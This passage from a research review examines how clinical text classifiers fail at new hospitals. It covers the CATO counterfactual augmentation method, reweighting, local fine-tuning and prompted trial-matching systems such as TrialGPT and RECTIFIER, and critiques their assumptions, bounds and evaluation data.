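The third factor, P(C | Y), describes which caregivers write about which patients. Feder and colleagues assume that only this factor can change at a new hospital. For example, epilepsy specialists might write 90% of the notes on patients with epilepsy at one hospital and 50% at another. Under this assumption, epilepsy is equally common at both hospitals and produces the same medical information, and a given caregiver would write about it in the same way.

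If C and Y are linked in the training data, a model can use a caregiver's style as a shortcut to the diagnosis, as in the earlier example of specialist phrasing. CATO therefore aims for a distribution without the link, where each of K caregivers is equally likely to write about any patient:

P(C | Y) = 1 ÷ K

Style now doesn't help predict the diagnosis, so the best classifier relies on X* alone. Feder and colleagues prove that this classifier has the same error rate however a hospital assigns its caregivers, and that no other classifier has a lower worst-case error rate. It may still do worse at the hospital where it was trained than a model that uses style, because style does help predict the diagnosis in that hospital's original notes.

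To approximate this distribution, CATO trains on every patient's note in every caregiver's style:

augmented error = (1 ÷ NK) × Σᵢ Σ_c loss(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of original notes, h is the model, and xᵢ(c) is the note that caregiver c would have written about patient i. The loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the true diagnosis, yᵢ. If three caregivers each wrote one note about each of two patients, only one of whom had had a stroke, there would be six notes, and each caregiver's style would appear once with a stroke and once without. The six notes still describe only two patients, so the model learns no more about strokes from them than from the original two.

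### Two ways to estimate the missing notes

Nobody can observe the note that another caregiver would have written, so both of CATO's methods use data from matched patients. Matched patients have the same diagnosis and similar auxiliary data, such as drugs, laboratory results and vital signs. The model needs the auxiliary data only during training.

The first method gives a large language model the original note and caregiver c's notes on matched patients, and prompts it to rewrite the original in c's style. Matching helps separate the caregiver's style from the characteristics of their patients. For example, a doctor might mostly see people with high blood pressure and always record the reading. A model given only this doctor's notes might treat high readings as part of the style and invent one for a patient with normal blood pressure. If it has the patient's real reading, it can use that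 instead.

The second method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics and works on vectors that represent whole notes. It starts with an earlier note on patient i, then adds the change between two notes on a matched patient, j, whose later note caregiver c wrote:

x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,earlier + (xⱼ,later − xⱼ,earlier)

In an invented example with two-number vectors, patient i's earlier note is (0.2, 0.5). Patient j's notes go from (0.3, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.9), a change of (0.3, 0.4). Adding that change to patient i's earlier note gives an estimate of (0.5, 0.9) for patient i.

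In the hospital data, the earlier note was the patient's last progress note and the later one was the discharge summary. Feder and colleagues matched each patient whose two notes had the same author to similar patients whose progress note was by that author but whose discharge summary was by someone else.

The result is a list of numbers, so a doctor can't read it to check for mistakes. It also uses nothing from patient i's real discharge summary, so it leaves out anything that happened to patient i after the progress note and includes patient j's later events instead.

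### When the assumptions fail

The theory and the two methods depend on several assumptions, and ordinary hospital practice can break each of them.

| Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| Only the assignment of caregivers changes between hospitals | The new hospital treats sicker patients |
| Every note contains the information needed for the diagnosis | A brief note leaves out the date of an earlier stroke |
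| The auxiliary data explain any link between who writes a note and what the patient is like | Staff send confused patients to a senior doctor, but confusion does not appear in the drug list or test results |
| Every caregiver sees every kind of patient | A stroke specialist never writes about patients without a neurological disease |
| Matched patients' notes would change in the same way under the same caregiver (difference-in-differences only) | The matched patient had a bleed after the progress note, so the "style" includes a bleed |

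The case of the confused patients would be hard to detect. The senior doctor's notes would mention confusion more often than other doctors' notes on seemingly identical patients, and CATO would treat the difference as a writing habit. Sanchez and colleagues point out that study design or outside knowledge can support some causal assumptions that observational data alone cannot reveal. A hospital would have to ask its staff how they assign patients.

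### What the error bound guarantees

Feder and colleagues also derive an upper limit on a model's error under the target distribution:

error ≤ error on augmented notes + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ N) + D + λ

The first term is the share of augmented training notes that the model misclassifies. The second term allows for chance in the choice of training patients, where δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. With 10,000 original notes and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.017. Extra rewrites do not reduce it, because N counts only the original notes.

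D measures how much the estimated notes differ from real ones. It is the total variation distance between the two sets for each caregiver, averaged over caregivers. The distance is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. This term can easily make the limit useless. If a reader could tell real notes from estimated ones 90% of the time in an even mix, the distance would be at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so the limit on the error rate would be 80% or more. The model might still do well, because the reader could be noticing punctuation that has no effect on the diagnosis.

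The paper defines the last term, λ, in two ways. In the main text, it is the extra error from learning on imperfect rewrites, which is zero when the rewrites are perfect. In the appendix proof, it is the best classifier's error on the augmented notes plus its error under the target distribution. If the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, this λ is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 even with perfect rewrites. The proof supports only the second definition, so the guarantee is weaker than the main text suggests.

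The bound also applies only to a model chosen before anyone looks at the training data, so a model fitted to those data needs a further allowance for overfitting. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding why the quality of the rewrites matters than for predicting accuracy at a hospital.

### Why not simply reweight the notes?

A hospital can also weaken the link between caregiver and diagnosis without writing anything, by giving more weight to unusual combinations of the two:

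weight = P(Y) × P(C) ÷ P(Y, C)

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes, 500 of them on patients with a particular condition. Specialists wrote 90% of those 500 notes and 10% of the rest.

| | Patient has the condition | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 450 notes, weight 0.56 | 50 notes, weight 5 |
| Other caregiver | 50 notes, weight 5 | 450 notes, weight 0.56 |

Each of the four groups now counts as 250 notes, so style no longer predicts the diagnosis. But 100 of the notes now carry half the total weight, so any oddities in them strongly affect the model. A common measure of this problem is the number of notes divided by the average squared weight. That average is 2.78, so the 1,000 notes are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones. If specialists wrote 99% of the notes on patients with the condition and 1% of the others, the unusual notes would each have a weight of 50,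 and the whole collection would be equivalent to only about 40 equally weighted notes.

The paper's bound for reweighting is meant to capture this problem, but the printed formula swaps the two distributions. It gives 1.64 instead of 2.78 for the first example and never exceeds 2 in a table like this one, however strong the link. The argument that reweighting needs more data is still correct, but the printed formula understates how much more.

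CATO, by contrast, takes medical content from all 1,000 notes and needs the 100 unusual ones mainly as examples of style. Fifty notes might be enough to show how specialists write about patients without the condition, even if they are too few to teach a model what such patients are like. Both approaches fail if there are no unusual notes, because there is nothing for reweighting to weight or for CATO, which matches patients on diagnosis, to imitate.

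Feder and colleagues used a simulation with eight caregivers to test how good the rewrites have to be. In the harshest version, augmentation moved each example's style only about 20% of the way towards the target caregiver's. Augmentation generally still beat reweighting with 600 training examples, but reweighting overtook the harshest version when there were enough examples. In the test with growing training sets, the highest accuracy was 0.849, compared with 0.934 for a classifier given only the medical content. A language model's errors can also alter the medical content, which the simulated errors never did.

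The study also compared augmentation with three methods that change the training objective instead of the notes. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty pushes a network to represent different caregivers' notes similarly. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which the same final classifier works best for every group. GroupDRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. These methods cannot introduce false facts into the notes, but they learn only from the existing notes.

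### Results on clinical notes

The main clinical test was marking medical concepts in notes. Feder and colleagues trained an encoder model, PubMedBERT, on MIMIC-III notes and tested it on i2b2-2010, a competition dataset. The labels in both sets followed the same guidelines. CATO, in its difference-in-differences form, raised precision on i2b2-2010 by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs.

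Naive augmentation, in which a language model wrote more examples, did slightly better than no augmentation on MIMIC-III. It also helped on i2b2-2010, but less than reweighting and the three training penalties. CATO helped the most there. The paper shows the F1 scores only as bars in a chart, so readers cannot reliably calculate what share of the gap was closed.

The second test was to divide notes into sections without seeing the headings, using private notes as the outside test set. Naive augmentation was the best method on MIMIC-III but did worse than the other methods on the private notes. CATO did best on the private notes but gave no improvement on MIMIC-III. A developer who could test only on MIMIC-III would therefore have chosen naive augmentation, the wrong method for the private notes.

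These comparisons don't isolate the effect of targeting, because the naive examples were text while CATO's were vectors. The paper also doesn't explain how one vector for a whole note trains a model to mark individual words.

A third test, found only in the appendix, does have F1 scores for both settings. The task was to find personal details, such as demographic traits, that remained after names, dates and other standard identifiers were removed. The outside notes came from i2b2-2006, an earlier competition.

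| Method | F1, MIMIC-III | F1, i2b2-2006 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.793 | 0.669 | |
| Naive augmentation | 0.804 | 0.665 | −3% |
| Reweighting | 0.799 | 0.700 | 25% |
| Reweighting and MMD penalty | 0.798 | 0.696 | 22% |
| CATO | 0.797 | 0.719 | 40% |

Naive augmentation again scored highest on notes from the training hospital but did not improve performance on the new notes. CATO recovered two fifths of the lost performance. Reweighting alone recovered a quarter, without needing a language model or risking fabricated content.

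Differences in style may not be the main cause of the loss. Without augmentation, precision fell from 0.806 on the home hospital's notes to 0.533 on the outside notes, while recall rose from 0.781 to 0.901. The model marked many passages that the annotators had not, which could easily happen if the two sets had different rules about what counts as a personal detail. CATO raised precision to 0.598 and left recall almost unchanged. It may have made the model less likely to mark passages, which would help under stricter labelling rules even if the model still relied on style as much as before.

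### A planted shortcut in restaurant reviews

The clearest evidence that targeting works comes from outside medicine, where Feder and colleagues could create the shortcut themselves. They trained a simple classifier on short restaurant reviews to predict whether the overall rating was at least 3 out of 5. They selected the reviews so that mentioning the food correlated strongly with the rating (0.72), but this correlation did not hold in the test.

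| Method | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive augmentation | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Rewriting to match a similar review | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO | 0.84 | 0.75 |

CATO, this time in its prompting form, recovered 0.11 of the 0.21 in accuracy lost to the shortcut, or about half. Naive augmentation, in which GPT-4 rewrote one review in the style of another chosen at random, slightly reduced accuracy. For CATO, GPT-4 instead imitated a review that had the same food and overall ratings as the original but differed in whether it mentioned the food. Reviewers had rated the food even when they did not write about it, so GPT-4 could add a remark that agreed with their opinion. The ratings play the role that vital signs and test results play with clinical notes.

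CATO also added more rewritten reviews (2,537) than naive augmentation (1,000) or rewriting to match a similar review (926). A comparison with equal numbers would show how much this mattered. The extra data probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because adding 1,000 naive rewrites did not help.

The researchers also knew what the shortcut was. At a hospital, someone has to guess whether a model relies on the author's style, the template, the type of note or something nobody has thought of. CATO does not remove any shortcut that its user has not named.

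### Was the test hospital new?

Some of the i2b2-2010 notes came from the same hospital as MIMIC-III, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. i2b2/VA's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (2010) lists discharge summaries from Beth Israel, taken from the MIMIC-II database, and notes from Partners HealthCare, also in Boston, and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. MIMIC-III updates MIMIC-II and covers the same hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, 2016). Feder and colleagues' appendix leaves Beth Israel out of its list of sources for i2b2-2010 and names the US Department of Veterans Affairs instead.

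The overlap is larger in the version that most researchers can now obtain. The competition had 826 labelled records, but *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* reports that only 426 remained after Pittsburgh's notes were removed. Fan, Li and Lussier (2017) used 73 of the Beth Israel summaries in *Semantic Modeling for Exposomics with Exploratory Evaluation in Clinical Context*. At least 17% of the smaller version therefore comes from the training hospital, and the share could be much higher. Some notes may appear in both datasets, though nobody has shown this.

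Familiar notes make the test easier for every model, so the loss from moving to a new hospital is probably larger than the test shows. CATO's measured gain could be too high if imitating Beth Israel's caregivers helped mainly on Beth Israel's notes, or too low if the model had little room to improve on them. Separate scores for the Beth Israel and Partners notes would show which is true.

The i2b2-2006 test does not have the same problem, because its data came from Partners, a different organisation, though in the same city. The appendix describes the dataset as a competition on obesity, but n2c2's *Data Sets*, the organisers' own list, gives its topics as de-identification and smoking and dates the obesity competition to 2008. The obesity data also came from Partners, so the test was at a different organisation whichever dataset was used.

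Notes from the two Boston organisations may also be unusually similar. Fan and colleagues looked at where discharge summaries mention drugs, procedures and other exposures. The sections had similar names and order of frequency at Beth Israel and Partners, with "Hospital course" and "History of present illness" the most frequent at both. Moving to a hospital with different templates could be considerably harder.

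### Do caregivers' styles cover another hospital's?

The theory covers a hospital that has the same K caregivers as the training hospital but assigns them differently. A real second hospital has other caregivers, whose styles are not in the training data. Success there also depends on the assumption that the differences among caregivers at one hospital resemble the differences between hospitals.

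Differences among authors within one hospital may resemble some of the differences between hospitals. Epilepsy models lost more accuracy when the author's specialty changed than when the hospital changed, and notes at the Mayo Clinic varied more between specialties than between two sites. MIMIC-III has more than 2 million notes by over 3,500 health professionals, and Johnson and colleagues report that the hospital used two different critical care record systems over the period. A model that has learned to ignore the differences among so many authors may well ignore some of the differences at other hospitals.

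But caregivers at one hospital also share habits. In brain scan reports, Mayo Clinic radiologists typically called white matter disease "leukoaraiosis", while Tufts radiologists wrote "chronic microangiopathy". If every Mayo radiologist used "leukoaraiosis", rewriting one's report in another's style would never produce "chronic microangiopathy". Shared templates and local abbreviations cause the same problem. CATO also cannot correct for a hospital that has different patients or leaves facts out of its records, because its causal model assumes that neither happens.

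The prompting method could in principle imitate notes from the new hospital. Those notes would not need labels if developers matched patients on drugs and test results alone, but developers would then lose the protection of matching on diagnosis. Feder and colleagues did not try this and imitated only the styles in MIMIC-III.

### How much can a rewrite change?

Earlier work on counterfactual augmentation mostly did the opposite of CATO, changing the label and leaving the rest of the text alone. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) gives the example of a film review that mentions the director Nolan. If an editor reverses the review's opinion but keeps the name, the name appears with both labels, so a model can no longer rely on it to predict the label. The paper proposes extra training constraints because models trained on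 such data alone do not always generalise well. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that freer rewrites worked better than minimal edits when a sentiment classifier was tested on unfamiliar data.

Free rewriting is riskier in a medical note because which details can safely change depends on what the model is being trained to do. In the appendix to the CATO paper, GPT-4 rewrites an invented discharge summary about a 58-year-old man with pneumonia. The new version calls him "a middle-aged man" and omits his high blood pressure and X-ray findings. The diagnosis of pneumonia is still correct, so the rewrite is acceptable for training a model to detect pneumonia. It would be a bad training example for a trial matcher, which might need his exact age or his history of high blood pressure.

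In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on 300 MIMIC-III notes. They told a small language model to change only the writing style. They called this CATO but did not describe using matched patients or auxiliary data, so they tested a simplified version. They used other software to list the medical terms in each note before and after rewriting, then mapped the terms to standard concepts so that synonyms would count as the same.

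| | Terms kept | Concepts kept | New concepts, relative to original number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rephrasing | 51% | 56% | 29% |
| Style-only prompt ("CATO") | 47% | 72% | 38% |
| Prompt listing terms to keep | 79% | 73% | 26% |

The style-only prompt lost more than half of the original terms but only 28% of the concepts, so many of the missing terms were probably reworded. The rewrites also contained 38 new medical concepts for every 100 in the original notes, which is harder to explain as rewording. In one published example, the rewrite changed a fever to a "high fever" and omitted two of the three discharge drugs.

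The last row is Cho and colleagues' own method. A small medical model first lists the terms that must not change, and the language model then rewrites the note around them. If the small model finds a share r of the important terms, the language model alters a listed term with probability ε, and it would alter an unlisted one with probability p, the expected share of altered terms is at most:

rε + (1 − r)p

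With r = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this is 0.14, compared with 0.5 without the list. The calculation assumes that the list does not cause the language model to make more errors in everything else. Protecting medical terms also preserves local vocabulary, so a rewrite that has to keep "leukoaraiosis" cannot prepare a model for a hospital that uses another name.

Cho and colleagues then trained models on the rewritten notes to predict readmission, death in hospital and length of stay. BERT did slightly better on all three tasks with the style-only rewrites than without augmentation, while Qwen-3 improved only on readmission. Their own method had the best average on every task. For BERT, it raised accuracy on readmission from 0.721 to 0.757 and on death from 0.897 to 0.929.

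The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always predicted survival would be right about 88.5% of the time on a similar test set. Johnson and colleagues report that 11.5% of adult patients in MIMIC-III died in hospital. Cho and colleagues also say that their method helps with shifts between hospitals, but they trained and tested it only on MIMIC-III. No published study appears to have repeated the original CATO experiments at another hospital.

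Newer work on untargeted rewriting is somewhat more encouraging about the loss of facts. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found that rephrased notes kept important information about how ill patients were, despite the change in style. Adding them to the training data for a model that assigns diagnosis codes raised macro-F1 on human-written notes from 0.174 to 0.214. Micro-F1, which gives common codes more weight, rose only from 0.564 to 0.570. On rare codes, macro-F1 more than tripled but reached only 0.045, so the model still missed or misassigned nearly all of them.

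## How does augmentation compare with local labels and with prompted models?

A hospital whose model makes too many errors can generate training text, label some of its own notes and train the model on those, or switch to a prompted model. No published study appears to have compared all three approaches on the same notes from a new hospital, so the evidence comes from separate experiments.

### Training on a few hundred local notes

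To fine-tune a model on local labels, staff choose a sample of notes, mark the correct answers and set some notes aside for testing. Training software then adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on the rest. From the labeled notes, the model learns how local staff word a fact and how the hospital's experts interpret it. It usually can't learn the experts' interpretation from generated text.

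In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) tested training on local labels at a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. They trained two versions of each of four encoder models, one on public datasets and one on local notes, to mark medical concepts such as problems, tests and treatments. Six clinical experts labelled 200 local notes, and 80% of the local data went into training. The versions trained on public data had F1 scores at least 15% lower on the Pakistani notes than on public test notes. Training on local notes instead raised F1 by 7.5% to 15%, even though the local collection had about a ninth as much labelled text. Each training run took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor (GPU).

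A gain of that size would recover between half and all of a 15% loss. Some models may have lost more than 15%, in which case the gain would recover a smaller share. The test set also had only about 40 notes.

GPT-3.5, prompted without local training, scored 3% to 17% higher on the Pakistani notes than on the public ones. So the Pakistani notes were probably no harder in themselves, and the encoder models lost accuracy because their training data didn't match those notes. Part of the mismatch may come from the labelling rules, because different people labelled the two collections.

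A hospital needs to label more notes when the fact it is looking for is rare. Nearly every note mentions a symptom or a treatment, but only 1.7% of the emergency notes at Latrobe Regional Hospital described self-harm. Rozova and colleagues estimate that labelling takes up to 20 person-hours per 1,000 notes, so it could take 20 hours to find about 17 examples of self-harm. This rarity helps explain why they needed six years of Latrobe notes to match the Melbourne score. Those six years contain about 190,000 notes, which would take up to 3,800 hours to label at that rate, so their estimate of 6,320 hours fits all ten years of notes better. Their classifier also has to learn the significance of each word or phrase from labelled notes, whereas a pretrained model already has some information about which words are related.

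Using a hospital's own notes can recover a lot of accuracy. Adjusting the Mayo Clinic's asthma program to another hospital's notes closed 77% of the gap. CATO closed 40% in its test on personal details, but the two tasks were very different. Adding University of Washington notes to the training data also raised the best social history score there.

Local labels are less practical for matching patients to trials, because each trial has new criteria. Stanford had more than 250 active cancer trials when Wornow and colleagues wrote their paper. Labelling even ten patients for each would require more than 2,500 chart reviews, and every new trial would add ten more.

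### Adapting a model without labels

Unlabelled notes are much easier to obtain than labelled ones, and they can be used for continued pretraining, in which software hides some words in local notes and trains the model to predict them. If "chronic microangiopathy" often appears near "white matter hypodensity", the model can learn that the terms are related before anyone labels a report. But it can't learn the local experts' labelling rules this way.

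The evidence for pretraining on the new hospital's notes is indirect, since it comes from pretraining on medical text in general. *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* reports a macro-F1 of 0.966 on external data for BioClinicalBERT, which had clinical pretraining, and 0.723 for a baseline BERT. The paper credits both clinical pretraining and fine-tuning on the task, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

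*Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* found the opposite for messages written by patients. After fine-tuning, general models beat clinical ones by 0.01 to 0.11 in macro-F1. Patients write differently from doctors, so pretraining on medical text may have prepared the clinical models poorly. The four encoder models in the Pakistani study were also pretrained on medical text, which included MIMIC-III notes for two of them, and they still lost accuracy. Pretraining on medical text probably helps most when that text closely resembles the notes the model will process.

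A hospital can also adapt the software that cleans the text. The Melbourne self-harm program corrects spelling with a dictionary of 43,909 known errors, which staff could extend without labelling any notes for self-harm. But the cleaning worked equally well at Latrobe, so a better dictionary had little to fix. Rozova and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to differences in language and in the self-harm itself, which more often involved swallowing medication.

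### How a prompted model handles a new trial

A prompted model receives the criterion and the patient's notes as text, so staff can screen for a new trial by replacing the criterion. COMPOSE also takes the criterion as text, but it learned to match criteria from enrolled patients. A prompted model relies on what it learned from a wide range of other writing, so it does not depend on the wording of a few trials.

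TrialGPT, which San Antonio later adapted, is the best-known example. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*. The system starts with one patient and searches for suitable trials in three stages.

In the first stage, GPT-4 writes up to 32 keywords about the patient, in order of importance. Two search methods, one based on exact words and the other on meaning, rank the trials for each keyword. Each ranking adds to the trial's score:

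contribution = 1 ÷ (i × (rank + 20))

Here i is the keyword's position in the list. A trial that both methods rank first gains 2 ÷ 21, or 0.095, for the first keyword but only 0.019 for the fifth. On average, TrialGPT could find 90% of the relevant trials by keeping the top 5.5% of the collection.

In the second stage, GPT-4 writes an explanation for each of a trial's criteria, identifies the relevant sentences in the patient's description and chooses a label. Inclusion criteria can be labelled "included" or "not included", and exclusion criteria "excluded" or "not excluded". Both can also be labelled "not enough information" or "not applicable". GPT-4 is therefore given the type of each criterion, whereas COMPOSE has to infer it from the wording. The third stage combines the labels into a score for the whole trial.

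Three doctors checked 1,015 patient-criterion pairs. TrialGPT's label was correct for 87.3% of them, compared with 88.7% to 90.0% for the individual doctors. It was less accurate on whole trials, with an AUC of 0.80 for identifying trials that should exclude the patient, compared with 0.62 for the best older model.

In a user study, two doctors screened 36 patient-trial pairs and took 42.6% less time with TrialGPT's help. Their accuracy was 97.2% with it and 91.7% without it, a difference of only two pairs.

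These results are good evidence that a prompted model can apply unfamiliar criteria, but weak evidence that it can interpret hospital records. The 183 patients in the main tests were synthetic, and their descriptions averaged 89 to 156 words, depending on the collection.

Wornow and colleagues used real notes, which averaged 2,711 words. They tested GPT-4 on 86 patients and 13 criteria, and tried four ways of dividing the work among prompts.

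| Criteria per prompt | Notes per prompt | Prompts | Cost | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 86 | $75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| All | One | 377 | $133 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| One | All | 1,118 | $781 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| One | One | 4,901 | $1,022 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Checking all the criteria against one note at a time gave the best micro-F1 and cost about $1.55 per patient at January 2024 prices. Checking one criterion at a time against all the notes gave the best macro-F1 but cost almost six times as much.

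The best earlier system, which used hand-written rules, had a micro-F1 of 0.91 and a macro-F1 of 0.75. GPT-4 beat it only with the refined criterion definitions. With the original definitions, GPT-4 had a micro-F1 of 0.85 and a macro-F1 of 0.75. Wornow and colleagues call their method zero-shot because the prompt contains no worked examples, but they used a few labelled patients to refine the definitions. The labels therefore improved the prompt instead of the model's weights.

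### Why the 2018 n2c2 competition can't test new criteria

Wornow and colleagues used notes from the 2018 n2c2 competition, a standard test for systems that match patients to trials using clinical notes. The dataset covers 288 patients with diabetes from two Boston hospitals, 202 for training and 86 for testing.

The same 13 criteria apply to both groups, so a program can do well without using the criteria's text. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* describes a program that combines rules with a separate classifier for each criterion that had enough examples of both answers. The classifier for an HbA1c between 6.5% and 9.5% can't adapt to a different range, because the range is not part of its input. Adding a fourteenth criterion would require new rules and perhaps another classifier.

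The competition also has no "unknown" label. If a patient's notes contain no HbA1c result, the correct answer is "not met", the same as for a result outside the range. A program can therefore score well without learning to tell a missing fact from a failed criterion, although a coordinator would order a test for a patient with no result and reject a patient whose result was out of range.

Researchers could use the same data for a limited test on new criteria by training a model on 12 of the 13 criteria, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this for each criterion. This would only work for models that take the criterion's text as input.

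### Fine-tuned and prompted models on the same patients

The clearest comparison of fine-tuned and prompted models on unseen trials is *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026). The researchers trained open Qwen models on 9,302 patient-trial pairs from 60 synthetic patients and tested the models on 6,975 pairs from 50 others. All the trials were relevant to the patient's condition, and the models had to decide whether the patient was eligible or excluded. Only 3.5% of the test pairs involved a trial that was also in the training or development data.

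The researchers fine-tuned some models to write a one-word verdict. TrialJev, their own design, instead calculates a score for each possible answer. The table shows accuracy by model size, in billions of parameters. A program that always answered "eligible" would be right 56.5% of the time.

| Method | Qwen3.5, 0.8 | Qwen3.5, 9 | Qwen3.5, 27 | Qwen3.8, 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted for one word | 56.0% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 61.7% |
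| Fine-tuned to write the verdict | 74.1% | 78.3% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| TrialJev | 70.7% | 78.3% | 81.0% | 81.8% |

The two largest TrialJev models scored 79.0% and 77.9% on 15 development patients from the same collection as the training patients, slightly below their scores on the main test. The sample is small, but these results show no sign that fine-tuning made the models dependent on familiar trials.

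Much of the largest models' accuracy gain from fine-tuning came from moving the cut-off for calling a pair eligible. Before fine-tuning, when the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had to choose between two lettered answers, it called only 24.4% of pairs eligible, although 56.5% were. Its accuracy was only 64.0%, but it ranked the pairs well, with an AUC of 0.860. Fine-tuning it on the same lettered answers raised its accuracy to 81.3% but its AUC only to 0.884.

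A hospital can move a cut-off without training a model. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question, without training it on their data. Its accuracy was 63.9% with the usual cut-off of 0.5. After they adjusted its probabilities using labelled pairs from the 15 development patients, its accuracy rose to 81.3%, about the same as the best fine-tuned models. A hospital with a few labelled patients may therefore do as well by adjusting a prompted model as by training one, if the model already ranks patients well.

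The test probably understates what prompting can achieve. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning and asked for one-word answers. They also tried asking for a short explanation first, but that version did worse than TrialJev, partly because a length limit cut off between 20 and 61 of its 200 answers. They did not prompt any of the strongest commercial models. The patient descriptions were short, so the results don't show how well either method works on long records.

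Results for trained matchers were much less encouraging in a Mayo Clinic study of real patients. The study, *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that finds relevant passages in a patient's record and uses a language model to turn them into vectors. A small classifier, trained on labelled patients, then uses the vectors to predict eligibility. The data came from 364 patients screened for five trials, mostly on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias.

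When the researchers left one trial out of training, scores on that trial dropped substantially, then rose steadily as they put more of its patients back. Part of the drop may come from having less training data, since leaving out the largest trial removed 158 of the 364 patients. But five trials also contain very few criteria to learn from, whereas the training data for TrialJev had an average of 155 trials per patient. The variety of trials probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

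Li and colleagues also report that their fine-tuned system matched or beat TrialGPT and GPT-4 on public benchmarks. However, they took those models' scores from the original papers, and on n2c2 their system was trained on the same 13 criteria it was tested on.

Neither prompted models nor trained models do better on every task. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, two small prompted models lost more accuracy than a trained classifier when moved from one platform's patient enquiries to another's. On the Veterans Affairs notes about parole and probation, a large prompted model with generated examples did better than every model trained on generated text.

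### Prompted matchers in real hospitals

Evidence from real records is growing but still limited. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* covers 31 studies and reports that 16 used synthetic data, 14 used real data and one used both. The 16 seem to include studies of the n2c2 notes, which are real notes with identifying details removed, so somewhat fewer used invented patients. In studies that compared models directly, GPT-4 consistently beat the others, including fine-tuned ones. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) cites a count of 519 evaluations of language models across healthcare, of which only 5% used real patient data.

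The strongest test so far is a randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, where staff used a prompted matcher called RECTIFIER to screen patients for a heart failure study. *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the counts.

| | RECTIFIER | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
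| Enrolled | 35 | 19 |

Staff also determined eligibility significantly faster with RECTIFIER, according to HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*. Patients were randomly assigned, so about the same share of each group should have been truly eligible, and manual screening probably missed many eligible patients or did not reach them in time. The enrolment figures matter most because patients whom the tool wrongly accepted can't inflate them, but the figures are small.

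This was not a test at a new hospital. 2 Minute Medicine's *A large language model demonstrates superior cost effectiveness* reports that RECTIFIER's developers designed and evaluated its prompts using 100 screened patients in earlier work on a heart failure trial. Staff elsewhere might have to revise the prompts for their own notes, and nobody has reported how much accuracy RECTIFIER would lose without those revisions.

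Other recent evaluations have the same limitation. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* tested how well a model screened patients for eligibility for an Alzheimer's drug at one memory clinic, and states that differences in documentation between institutions may affect performance. The San Antonio study covered one trial at one site. None of these studies ran the same prompted matcher on the same trial at two hospitals.

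A new trial can require little work. In San Antonio, Syed and colleagues needed about four hours of staff time to set up the matcher, compared with 20 minutes to review each chart by hand. The matcher therefore made up for its setup time after 12 patients, not counting the time to check the patients it flagged.

### What prompting leaves unsolved

Prompting avoids overfitting to a handful of criteria or to one hospital's phrasing, because the model doesn't train on either, but several other causes of failure remain.

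A model cannot find a fact that staff never recorded. Li and colleagues searched the Mayo Clinic records of 364 patients for the information that the five trials required. They found every patient's age and sex but no usable cognitive test scores or gene tests. Published accuracy figures can leave out criteria for which data are missing. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* excluded criteria on biological samples, life expectancy and contraception from its test because the patients' reports had no data on them. A coordinator would still have to check those criteria.

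Even when a fact is in the record, the model may never receive it, because many systems select only the passages that seem most relevant to save money or fit within the model's input limit. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) notes that the evidence for a criterion may be spread over several documents and dates. Wornow and colleagues found that selecting passages could cut the text by half or more and still beat the hand-written rules on macro-F1, but it never quite matched the rules' micro-F1.

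Passage selection can itself cause errors. Li and colleagues keep four passages per patient, and their printed formula ranks each passage by the sum of its similarities to all the criteria. If a trial has 20 criteria, a general summary with a similarity of 0.5 to each scores 10. A report that settles one criterion, with a similarity of 0.9 to that one and 0.4 to the other 19, scores 8.5. The formula would rank the summary higher, even if the report showed that the patient had to be excluded. Searching separately for each criterion avoids this but takes more prompts.

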